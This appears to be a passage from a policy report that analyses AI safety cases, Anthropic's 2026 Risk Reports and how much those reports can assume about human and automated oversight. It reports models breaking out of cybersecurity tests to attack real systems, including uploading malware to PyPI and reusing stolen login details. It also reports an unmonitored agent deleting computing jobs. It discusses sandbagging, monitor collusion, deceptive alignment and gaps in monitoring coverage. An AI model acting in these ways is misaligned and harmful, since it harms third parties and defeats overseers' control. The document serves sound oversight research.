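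The reviewers also could not tell what setting the safety case covered. DeepMind wrote that it applied to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind itself or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and controls Search, Android and Chrome. The reviewers had no hazard log, no estimate of residual risk, and no account of which teams would use the model or under what oversight. DeepMind may have intended the document as research, in which case some of these omissions are reasonable. But the reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, and they could not assess whether the argument was strong enough for the risk.

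### The BIG argument and the place of human oversight

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structure for a safety case that covers the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case links its ethical, social and technical claims so that readers can trace the connections. A grounded case relies on established safety practice, including hazard analysis.

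The structure has three levels. The top level is an ethical argument about whether the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly shared among everyone affected. A system that gave one group all the risk and none of the benefit would fail at this level. The middle level is a system argument, which describes the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios and derives safety requirements from them. The bottom level is a model argument, which shows that the AI model is safe enough for its part in the system and has separate versions for single-purpose and general-purpose models.

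One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. The first hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire. To control it, the system must identify 95% of active fires in the area it photographs, locate each within 200 metres, and alert the services within three hours of the fire starting. The second hazard is that a false alarm sends crews to the wrong place, so the system may raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Because each number comes from a hazard, a firefighter could say whether three hours is soon enough, but would find it much harder to question a pass mark on a general test of image recognition.

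Habli and colleagues place human oversight in the system argument, alongside backup components and automatic monitoring, so developers would need evidence for almost all of it. They warn that oversight can fail even when a person is formally in charge. The cause may be technical, if the person cannot see how the AI reached its decision, or organisational, if staff do not feel safe disagreeing with the AI or are too few to step in. The ethical argument also matters, because people whose autonomy the system restricts cannot oversee it effectively. A hospital that relied on doctors to check an AI's advice would presumably have to show that they had the time, information and authority to reject it.

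### What Feakins, Habli and Morgan criticise

Feakins and colleagues apply the same thinking to safety cases for frontier AI. Their main complaint is that AI developers build a model, test it, and only then argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad enough. Aerospace engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to design decisions made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues fear that AI safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that merely confirm a decision already made. They also find faults in the reasoning. In the template from Goemans and colleagues, for example, the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks is supported directly by evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough.

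An example from Habli and colleagues shows why it matters when hazards are identified. Researchers trained an AI system to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Sudden large changes in dose can seriously harm a patient, and the system recommended them in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The rate fell to 8% after the researchers changed what the system was trained to optimise and some of the data it used, then retrained it. A test just before release could have revealed the problem, but fixing it would still have required retraining. The new rate was still more than twice the clinicians', so a hospital would need other controls or a reason to accept the difference.

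The complaint about timing is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who say developers should sketch the safety case during development and use the sketch to choose safeguards. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this discussion but consider it too brief.

Their own worked argument runs from a top goal to evidence in four stages:

1. The top goal is that the frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact.
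2. Two hazardous events could defeat that goal. One involves the model's capabilities relating to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others.
3. For each event, the developer claims to have controlled the risk during development, at deployment and after deployment.
4. Each of these claims rests on evidence, which must be data or test results and not a further claim.

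They also show how a developer might reduce the risk from weapons. The model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove everything relevant. The developer therefore trains the model on human ratings of its replies, so that it learns to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so the developer also trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risks, including the risk that training on human ratings makes the model more likely to flatter its users. A threat model about weapons would probably leave out flattery, but a hazard log should record it because one of the controls can make it worse.

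The worked argument does not fully meet the engineers' own standard. Its top goal does not specify a particular setting, and Feakins and colleagues based the two hazardous events on earlier sketches by AI researchers, not on a study of who would use the system and how. They offer the argument only as an illustration and say there are many other hazardous events. Still, it suggests that safety engineers also find it hard to start from the setting when the system is a general-purpose model.

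Feakins and colleagues also have trouble with severity. They ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides. Studying the setting can show how much damage is possible, but it can't settle how much is acceptable. They also observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite, and suggest applying the British rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that rule, a safety measure can be left out only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and no cost would be if the harm were infinite. Somebody still has to put a finite value on the harm or set a limit on its probability.

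### Who would state what

McDermid and colleagues call work on the model itself "upstream" safety and work on a particular application "downstream" safety. They want the two connected, with the model's developer passing on what it knows to the companies that build on the model.

The developer would first describe general ways in which the model departs from what people intend, which McDermid and colleagues call deviation classes. For example, a model may perform worse when conditions differ from its training data. A self-driving car company would then work out what this means on the road. If its car learned to drive in France, the company would ask whether there are German signs the car has never seen, and whether missing one could put it on a dangerous path.

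The developer would also report "particular risks", engineers' term for failures with far-reaching effects. For example, when an aircraft engine breaks apart, the debris can cut power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. For AI, McDermid and colleagues suggest as examples the theft of a model's weights, or a fault that hits the booking systems for every form of transport at the same time.

They do not discuss the three statements in a safety case, but their proposal implies roughly this division:

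| Statement | Model developer | Company that builds the application |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Deviation classes, and dangers that exist in any setting | Hazards that these create in its product |
| Oversight | Safeguards in the model and its online service, and how they fail | Who supervises the product, and with what staff and authority |
| Severity | Harm that could spread across many industries | Harm to the people its product affects, under its industry's rules |

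Regulators would divide the work similarly. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for example, would assess AI that plans ships' voyages. A national AI regulator would deal with direct uses of general-purpose models, such as attempts to influence elections, and with risks that cross industries. It would also advise the specialist regulators.

Exchanging information would be especially useful when several safeguards share a weakness. A company might use one model to plan a voyage and another to check the plan, and count them as two layers of protection. If both come from the same underlying model, or learned from the same data, they may make the same mistake. The company can't know that the models are related unless the developer tells it. Nobody has yet shown that the scheme works, and McDermid and colleagues describe their deviation classes as speculative.

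### A model with no single setting

The main objection is that a general-purpose model has no single setting to analyse. Buhl and colleagues say it is "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually when many people can use a system for almost anything. To illustrate with invented numbers, if people in each of 200 occupations use a model for 50 tasks, and each task can involve ten combinations of tools, there are 100,000 uses. Applying four guidewords to each use produces 400,000 questions. At ten minutes a question, the analysis would take about 67,000 hours, or roughly 40 years for one person. Engineers would group similar uses, but they would first have to know what the uses were.

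*ARGOS* (2026), a proposed method for deriving safety requirements for robots, criticises existing automated tools because they start from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" or "lift". That approach fails when a robot takes open-ended instructions, because its behaviour then depends on what its user asks for. McDermid and colleagues admit that analysing a component apart from its use is difficult even in traditional engineering. One of them advised on an electric motor that carmakers could fit in several arrangements, such as one per wheel or one per axle. Covering all the arrangements was more complex than analysing a single design.

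Habli and colleagues reply that developers need not assess every use in advance. Some abilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining oversight, are worrying in any setting. They want the developer to ensure, with high confidence, that the model does not show such behaviour, and they want the safety risk assessed as soon as a setting is defined.

The second half of this reply works well when a company deploys a model in a particular product or workplace. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) analysed a generic AI company that uses a coding agent internally. They stated their assumptions about oversight, listed six unacceptable losses and identified eight hazards, one of which is that the safeguards no longer match the model's abilities. They also found that public documents named somebody who could widen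 a deployment but nobody who could narrow it, a gap that testing the model would not have revealed. They concede that other analysts might well list different hazards, and that a definitive risk assessment would need data that companies do not publish. Buhl and colleagues also suggest that safety cases may have to cover specific applications instead of general release, so the two sides are fairly close on this point.

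The reply is much weaker for a model that anyone with an account can use for any purpose, because there may be no company downstream to do the analysis. A national regulator would face the same 400,000 questions. The developer would have to rely on the first half of the reply and show that the model lacks dangerous abilities or tendencies. That is harder to show for a model like OpenAI's Astra, which can sandbag undetected if evaluators push it to.

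McDermid and colleagues agree that analysis by hand is intractable at this scale and pace, and propose automating it, perhaps with general-purpose AI. This could save much of the 40 years, but the tool would need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a hazard analysis of such tools, which found hazards including reports issued with unresolved errors and system descriptions altered to steer the result. If the tool used the same model as the system it was analysing, it might also share that model's blind spots.

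The engineers' approach is therefore most convincing for defined products and workplaces, including AI companies' own use of their models. It can also help with a general release, because part of the setting is fixed even when the uses vary. A developer knows, or can find out, who has accounts, which filters run on which platforms, who receives alerts and who can shut the service down. It can analyze the hazards in this fixed part without predicting what its customers will ask for. The contractor platforms that Anthropic overlooked were in the fixed part.

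## Can the relevant threats be listed?

Hazard logs, sets of capability thresholds and sets of priority threats are all lists of threats. Even a numerical estimate of risk starts from a list of events whose probabilities the developer adds up. But a safety case concerns everything the system might do, so the developer also needs a reason to believe that the threats missing from its list add little risk. Anthropic argues that a short list is enough if the threats on it are representative of the rest. Critics such as thezvi reply that dealing with the threats a developer has thought of shows little about the others. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is useful for testing this disagreement because it includes an explicit argument about the threats it doesn't list.

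### Eight pathways and the remainder

Anthropic's August section on misalignment lists eight pathways through which a model could make a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic listed the same eight in February, when it rated how much protection it had against each. That protection comes partly from the model's apparent lack of dangerous goals and partly from monitoring and related safeguards.

| Pathway | Protection from lack of dangerous goals | Protection from monitoring |
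|---|---|---|
| Deliberately doing poor safety research across many tasks | Strong | Weak |
| Tampering with a few important safety experiments or systems | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding flaws in code for later models to exploit | Moderate | Moderate |
| Poisoning the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying weights to an outside server and operating from there | Moderate | Moderate |
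| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a long time | Moderate | Weak |
| Undermining research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Skewing decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

In August Anthropic divided the expected harm from misaligned models into three parts:

total harm = harm through the eight pathways + harm through other pathways + harm from engineered misalignment.

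Engineered misalignment is misalignment that a person or an AI system causes on purpose, for example by adding poisoned examples to the training data. The other two parts cover misalignment that nobody intended. Anthropic's detailed analysis, which gives probabilities in words and shares of harm prevented, applies only to the eight pathways. Anthropic needs separate arguments that the risk from the two parts outside those pathways is low.

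In thezvi's rough description, the reasoning about unlisted pathways is that the listed ones are the clearest forms the danger could take and are unlikely, so the less clear forms are probably unlikely too. In February, Anthropic had said it did not believe that anyone deeply understood the range of such risks. It claimed only that the eight pathways, together with others that share their risk factors and respond to similar safeguards, cover "the vast majority of relevant risk".

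For engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that it is hard to plant a harmful behaviour that survives training and escapes detection, and that few people would want to cause a catastrophe this way. thezvi objects that somebody might plant a flaw for a limited purpose and cause something much worse by accident. Anthropic also warned in its February report that poisoned data could include detailed instructions for getting past safeguards, so a model that followed them might evade safeguards more competently than one that became misaligned by chance. But Anthropic doubted that the instructions would help much, since the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker had not foreseen.

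### Do the safeguards carry over?

A list of threats can cover nearly all the risk before a developer adds safeguards but very little of it afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system without safeguards has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe over some period. Listed threats account for 3.8 percentage points and unlisted ones for 0.2, so the list covers 95% of the risk. The developer then adds safeguards that cut the risk from listed threats by 99%, to 0.038 percentage points.

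If the same safeguards also cut the unlisted risk by 99%, the total falls to 0.04%, well within a limit of 0.1%. If they have no effect on unlisted threats, the total is 0.238%, and the listed threats account for only 16% of it. The developer would then have to cut the unlisted risk by about 70% to meet the limit. So even if Anthropic is right that its pathways cover most of the risk, its conclusion also depends on the safeguards working against threats it did not list.

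The table gives some evidence that they would. Anthropic counts the lack of dangerous goals as at least moderate protection on all eight pathways, and a model without such goals would also have no motive to follow a ninth. This would not help against harm that a model causes without dangerous goals. In February Anthropic included "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations among the possible causes of sabotage, but according to thezvi the August version explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, the cases that Anthropic's main protection covers least.

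thezvi makes a related point with an idea from machine learning. Researchers judge a model on a held-out test set, meaning examples it did not see in training, because a good score on familiar examples may show only that it has learned those examples. In the same way, good defences against eight threats are evidence about a ninth only if the developer did not design the defences with those eight in mind. Anthropic did have them in mind, so its success on the list probably overstates how well it would cope with a surprise.

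The list has also changed. The Anthropic pilot report that METR (2025) reviewed listed nine pathways, and one of them, leaks, is missing from the 2026 list. Dropping it may have been sensible, but a representative list should at least come with reasons for such changes.

### What an exclusion allows a reader to conclude

Developers sometimes leave threats out deliberately. In February Anthropic described its ASL-3 safeguards as highly protective against most attackers who try to steal a model's weights, but it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources or backing, and sophisticated insiders. These insiders are people who have lasting access to the systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access. Anthropic explained that defending against states and such insiders would take more security than it had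 achieved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), on the security blog ai.rud.is, says that the exclusions remained in August, when Anthropic added that no frontier developer met that higher standard.

This implies that the safeguards might fail against a determined state, but it doesn't imply that such a theft is unlikely. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic even expects the incentive to steal weights to grow as it closes the legitimate ways of getting unrestricted access to its models.

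Excluding a threat also makes any conclusion that relies on the exclusion conditional. For example, the claim that small groups are very unlikely to make a biological weapon with a protected model might hold only if nobody steals the model and passes it on. To remove the condition, the developer has to estimate how likely theft is and what would follow. In the earlier example of stolen weights, theft alone was enough to exceed the 0.1% limit.

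The reason for an exclusion affects how much comfort a reader can take from it:

| Excluded threat | Reason | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed attackers and sophisticated insiders | Anthropic cannot yet defend against them | That they are unlikely to succeed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Attackers lack materials more than knowledge | That AI gives them no help |
| Honest mistakes by a model | The August analysis covers only misalignment | That mistakes are rare or harmless |

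The nuclear exclusion is the most reassuring of these because it is based on how much risk AI adds. Anthropic gave this reason in a footnote in February and said it was still working on nuclear risks with the US Department of Energy. State attackers are excluded because the defence against them is inadequate, which makes that exclusion the least reassuring.

### A listed threat with a narrower argument

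A safety case can also list a threat but address only part of it. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found this problem in the February report. The listed threat was that AI would greatly speed up research in some important field, such as weapons, robotics or AI itself. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and used AI research as a proxy for every other field.

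METR objected that research can speed up dramatically long before AI automates all of it. Progress could become far faster if AI systems did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, while people still chose the overall direction. METR thought AI research was probably a good early indicator for other fields, but wanted Anthropic to argue for this, for instance by comparing AI with human experts in several fields.

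The evidence was narrower still. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to show that the model lacked the ability. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

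Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the question directly, yet Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received, but noted that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result. Staff read in the survey's opening line that their answers would help rule the capability in or out, which could also have biased the result.

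Another survey result bears more directly on acceleration. Anthropic reported that the median respondent estimated a 100% productivity gain from Opus 4.6. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily double the speed of progress, which also depends on computing power. METR also doubts, based on its own experiments, that people estimate such gains well. Still, a safety case about acceleration should have explained why a reported doubling was not a warning sign.

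METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. The months of public use could not have justified releasing the model, because they came after the release.

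By August Anthropic had looked at other fields, including biotechnology, energy and semiconductors, but there was still little evidence. thezvi notes that Anthropic's figure for robotics, a 10% acceleration, came from one interviewee.

### Many systems acting together

Lists of threats usually describe what one system might do, but some harms depend on how many systems do the same thing at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and each has a 1% chance on any day of putting excessive load on a shared database, which fails if 100 copies do this on the same day. If the copies go wrong independently, about ten do so on a typical day, and the chance of reaching 100 is negligible. If they all go wrong together because the same unusual input reaches every copy, the database fails about once every 100 days. A test of one copy would find the same 1% rate in both cases.

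Harm can also build up from actions that are individually too small to reach a threshold. If each of the 1,000 copies caused $2 million of damage, each would fall far below a $1 billion threshold, but together they would cause $2 billion. Systems can also affect one another, for example when one agent acts on another's mistaken report, or when a model that should monitor an agent helps it hide something. This is why the method of Clymer and colleagues has a separate step for groups of subsystems.

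Anthropic considered two of these possibilities in February. One was that copies of Opus 4.6 might share a harmful plan, which they would have to do in plain text, through channels that staff or automated monitors watch. Anthropic expected someone to notice a plan spreading to hundreds of copies over a few days, and expected most routes to catastrophe to take at least that long to become irreversible.

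The other possibility was that Claude models used as monitors would cover for the model they were checking. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts and found few important failures, and small tests that gave a monitor a reason to overlook another copy's bad behaviour turned up nothing worrying. However, those tests relied largely on another Claude model for grading.

These arguments are reasonable for copies that need to communicate, but copies of the same model may react the same way without communicating. They also don't cover systems from different companies, which no single developer can test together. Anthropic rates the "absolute" risk, meaning the risk if every developer had models and practices like its own. But in its February sections on sabotage and automated research, it extended its own rating to the industry without analysing how the systems might interact.

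### Did the incidents of 2026 fall inside the lists?

Since disclosing the three break-ins during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic has found a fourth, which its first search had missed. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 had been told it had no internet access, but it did. According to Anthropic, the model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

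The AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it ran one challenge 122 times in July, having deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of those runs, models acted against real targets, ai.rud.is reports. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

| Incident | Was it on Anthropic's list? |
|---|---|
| Models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests | No. Cyberattacks were not a priority threat, and the attacks followed none of the eight pathways |
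| An agent at Anthropic deleted a large number of computing jobs, apparently by mistake | Perhaps in February, when the threat included innocent mistakes, but not in August |
| Filters against biological weapons were off on contractor platforms | Yes. The safeguard failed, not the list |

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not refute a list of routes to catastrophe. Anthropic also argues that the cyber incidents were not a new kind of misalignment. It attributes them to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It had reported milder forms of both before, so the causes were familiar even though the route was not on the list. But Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing "did not anticipate them". It had never tested a model on an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality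 and had no permitted solution.

The incidents also suggest that safeguards carry over partly to unlisted threats. Anthropic found that the filters on one released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth, and that those in its coding product's automatic mode would have blocked two. A newer monitor reads the model's reasoning and is designed to catch sabotage and reckless behaviour. It would have missed the PyPI attack, the most serious incident, because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated.

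thezvi draws a similar lesson from failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In thezvi's account, the corruption of OpenAI's training process was mostly a side effect and not the aim. The result could resemble one of Anthropic's pathways, poisoned training data, without the motive that Anthropic's analysis looks for.

### What would settle the question

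A record of how often incidents fall outside lists published beforehand would be much better evidence than a handful of cases. Developers would publish their lists with a rule for deciding what counts as a match, and someone independent would classify each later incident. The rule has to be published before the incidents happen, because otherwise a broad heading such as "misalignment" could be read to cover almost anything. If 20 incidents all fell inside the lists, the true share falling outside could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 5% would require 59 incidents, all inside the lists. Both figures assume that the incidents are independent and typical.

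Public databases could supply some of the cases. The OECD's monitor, for example, labels events as AI incidents or hazards. But one of its entries, *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* (2026), is about the publication of the August Risk Report, so researchers would first have to separate events from news about risk.

A harder problem is that developers tend to find the kinds of incident they look for. Anthropic's internal monitors check for contributions to the eight pathways, along with deception, sabotage and a few other kinds of behaviour. An incident that fits none of these is less likely to be recorded, which would make the lists seem more complete than they are. thezvi suggests that the monitors should also flag anything they cannot explain. Wide searches also help. After discovering the fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million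 transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

Even a good record would consist mostly of small incidents, and catastrophes might happen in different ways. Developers could therefore also test their safeguards directly on held-out threats, which their own list cannot provide. Once the safeguards were final, outsiders who had not seen the list would write new threats, and testers would measure how many the safeguards stopped.

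In the meantime, a safety case can make some allowance for unlisted threats. A developer with a 0.1% limit might require the listed threats to stay below 0.05% and reserve the rest, although the size of the reserve would be a guess. The developer should also commit to reopening the case after a serious incident that the list did not cover. In February Anthropic published a table of circumstances that would cast doubt on its conclusions about sabotage. The table included a model attempting something that raised the risk from one of the eight pathways, but not a serious incident outside all eight.

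## Which oversight may a safety case take for granted?

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic called serious harm from sabotage very unlikely when people closely review the work of models with limited abilities, but "highly plausible" when models do senior technical work with very little oversight. Its rating of the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 as very low therefore depends partly on how closely people were actually checking the model's work.

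The two situations differ in both the model's ability and the amount of review, so readers cannot tell which matters more. Anthropic gives no likelihood for a highly capable model whose work people review closely, although developers would most like to rely on that combination as their models improve. The combination may not last long, because Anthropic expects that organisations would let models as able as its own research scientists do significant technical work with very little human oversight. Staff have a reason to check a better model's work less, so a developer can't simply reuse one model's account of oversight in the next model's safety case.

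Developers and reviewers have to decide how much oversight to assume when they assess a system. They can assume none, the oversight that the developer designed, or the oversight that records show was operating.

### One agent, three verdicts

The choice can reverse the verdict on the coding agent from the earlier worked example. The agent's tasks include ten seriously harmful actions a year. As before, reviewers catch 99% of the harmful actions they see, one in 1,000 of those that get through causes a billion-dollar accident, and the risk limit is 0.1% a year. Suppose company policy requires reviewers to read every task, but records show that they read only 85% last year.

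| Oversight assumed | Harmful actions that get through per year | Billion-dollar accidents per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1% | Fails |
| As designed: reviewers read every task | 0.1 | 0.01% | Passes |
| As measured: reviewers read 85% | 1.5 unread + 0.085 read but missed | About 0.16% | Fails |

A safety case is strongest if the system passes with no oversight, because staff cuts or a faulty monitor cannot undo that result. An argument from inability is meant to show this. But few highly capable systems would pass, and a company that would never run the agent without reviewers could reasonably object that the 1% figure describes a deployment nobody intends. The figure is still worth publishing alongside the 0.01%, because the comparison shows that the safety case relies on the reviewers to reduce risk a hundredfold. A board can then judge how much evidence to demand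 about them.

Before a first release, a developer has no records of its oversight in practice, so it can often describe only the planned oversight. A reviewer can check whether the plan would be good enough if staff followed it. But staff may not follow it, or may follow it only on paper, like the overseers Habli and colleagues describe, who are formally in charge but unable to step in.

Records correct for this, but they describe last year's workload and staffing, and only in the parts of the company that kept them. Using them can also count the reviewers' effect twice if the developer measured its rate of harmful actions with the reviewers already at work. A sensible compromise would be to approve a first release based on the oversight as designed, with a pilot to check it and some margin for shortfalls, and to rely on measured oversight from then on.

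### What Anthropic's coverage figures show

According to Anthropic's February report, people had to review code before it entered the company's shared codebases. A Claude model also reviewed the code but could not block changes. The shared codebases held the large majority of the important code for developing models and running infrastructure, but only some of the research code.

A separate Claude model monitored Claude Code, the coding agent that staff used most. For more than 90% of staff, it checked at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. It raised around 10,000 alarms a week. Other Claude models removed common false alarms and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. That is about one transcript for every 500 alarms, though the researcher presumably chose the more worrying transcripts.

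Figures like these are most informative about repeated behaviour. If the supervisor had an independent 10% chance of checking each suspicious action and always recognised what it saw, it would have a 90% chance of noticing at least one of 22 such actions. Similarly, Anthropic was reasonably confident that its measures together would detect a model with the abilities of Opus 4.6 if the model attempted many actions that strongly suggested sabotage. For a single harmful change to shared code, the mandatory human review matters more than the sampling.

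The 10% figure doesn't establish how much of the agent's work the supervisor sees. The unmonitored staff's share of the agent's activity may differ from their share of the workforce. If they ran half of that activity, the supervisor would check only 5% of all edits and commands. But when the supervisor checks an action, it also reads what the agent did earlier in the session. In a session of 20 actions, each with an independent 10% chance of triggering a check, it would read about 60% of the actions on average. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic describes its automated monitoring as covering "a large majority" of internal Claude Code use. All these descriptions could be accurate, but a reader who took "large majority" to mean most actions might be badly mistaken.

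Coverage also does not show whether the reviewer would recognise sabotage or whether anybody would act in time. Anthropic tested the supervisor on sample transcripts, but it did not test its automated monitoring end to end. It called its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest" and relied heavily on evidence that Opus 4.6 had limited abilities and no dangerous goals.

By August the oversight had changed considerably, as thezvi and ai.rud.is describe:

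| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Review of code entering shared codebases | People, plus a Claude model | A newer Claude model; apparently less human review |
| Automated checks on coding agents | At least 10% of edits and commands, for over 90% of staff | For most staff, all replies with extended reasoning from the most common agent software, and 25% of potentially consequential actions together with the prompts behind them |
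| Full records that researchers read | About 20 a week | About 50 a week |

The entry about human review is an inference by thezvi, who takes Anthropic's August description to imply that people no longer do most internal code reviews. This would fit with The Next Web's report that Claude now writes a large majority of the code that enters Anthropic's production codebases. If thezvi is right, one of the main premises of the February argument stopped holding within six months, while automated coverage grew. Comparing coverage figures can't show whether the new arrangement is better or worse overall.

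Even the August figures were averages over monitored settings only. According to ai.rud.is, the agent that deleted many computing jobs at Anthropic was started by an employee whose work wasn't monitored. The further agents it launched weren't monitored either. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record that could confirm this. It has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the incident. Monitoring still doesn't cover every employee, so a reviewer can't infer anything about the rest from a percentage for monitored staff.

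### Eleven months without the biological-weapons filters

The gap between designed and measured oversight was widest on the contractor platforms where Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run. These platforms covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's stronger protections were supposed to include manual vetting of anyone exempt from those filters. The contractors were in effect exempt, but the outside vendors that employed them did the vetting. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about.

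A setting meant only for internal use had turned off both the filters' blocking and the log of what they flagged. Anyone who looked for flagged exchanges from these platforms would have found none and could have concluded that there was nothing to flag. An empty log supports a safety case only if the developer knows that the filter was running.

Anthropic was right to raise its February rating after discovering the gap, even though its search of the exchanges found no clearly concerning misuse. A risk rating concerns what could have happened, and for eleven months a safeguard that the rating relied on was missing from part of the service.

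Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short and it believes serious help with a weapon takes sustained use over weeks. thezvi is less sure, since an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer. The volume of use also weakens Anthropic's argument a little, because the contractors averaged about 2,660 exchanges each, or eight a day for eleven months, so one person could have had many short conversations. The search is better evidence because a Claude model examined every message people sent during the period, but it depends on that model recognising dangerous content.

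In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, which was available to them for about two weeks and was also running without the blocking filters. Anthropic closed the route on the day it learned of the problem, and nobody took model weights or customer data. A safety case that took the filters and the access limits for granted would have been wrong about both.

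### Why customers' oversight belongs in the case

Much of the oversight a model receives after release comes from outside its developer. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) raised this problem in March, when it assessed a separate report on Opus 4.6 that was nearly identical to the sabotage section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", although it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

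METR found several steps in the argument weak. For example, it was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from pre-release tests. Models can recognise that a test is artificial, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some misaligned behaviour. If the tests are weaker evidence than Anthropic thought, the safety case has to rely more on oversight.

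Anthropic had also listed the assumptions that determine whether its conclusion would hold for later models. METR wanted to add the assumption that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale in a way that plausibly gives the model more opportunity for sabotage than it has at Anthropic. This assumption could be false if another developer had less thorough safeguards. METR thought that would substantially weaken Anthropic's case against one of its eight pathways, sabotage of research at other AI developers.

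The February report shows why the assumption matters. Anthropic counted monitoring and related safeguards as moderate protection on that pathway. But it had no monitoring of its own for sabotage among outside users, apart from ordinary channels for users and researchers to report strange behaviour voluntarily. Presumably it was relying at least partly on the other developers to watch the model. Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies, including some frontier AI developers, to use Opus 4.6 substantially, and acknowledged that it knew less about how they would use it.

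Most of the risk could come from a customer whose oversight is weaker than the developer's. As a hypothetical example, suppose a developer and a customer give the same model equal amounts of equally dangerous work. If the developer's oversight lets 1% of harmful actions through and the customer's lets 50% through, about 98% of the harmful actions that get through would happen at the customer. An assessment of only the developer's own use would miss nearly all the risk, even if its coverage figures were accurate.

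*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises Anthropic's separate argument from August that outside use carries less risk because customers probably use the models less than Anthropic does and in more conservative ways. That is plausible, but lower volume may not be enough to reduce the risk. If the customer in the example did only a tenth as much work as the developer, it would still account for 83% of the harmful actions that got through.

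Anthropic's main monitoring argument from August applies only to its internal use. The argument has four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would happen where Anthropic is watching, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then limit the harm. If each step had a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about 66% of the time. For a customer that does very little monitoring, the second step fails even if the model behaves exactly as it would at Anthropic.

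A developer is sometimes better placed than its customers to notice a problem. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has caught several attacks on customers' own systems, made through stolen accounts or access keys, only by comparing many requests over time. It cannot do this for customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data, though it plans to move towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models. Until that happens, a safety case cannot rely on this check for every customer and would have to show that the customers without it have something similar.

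A developer can't inspect every customer, but it could treat the largest ones separately. It could contractually require a minimum level of monitoring from a government or rival developer that gives a model wide access, and ask for figures. For ordinary customers, it could assume no oversight on their side and limit what the model may do accordingly.

### What the law required in December 2026

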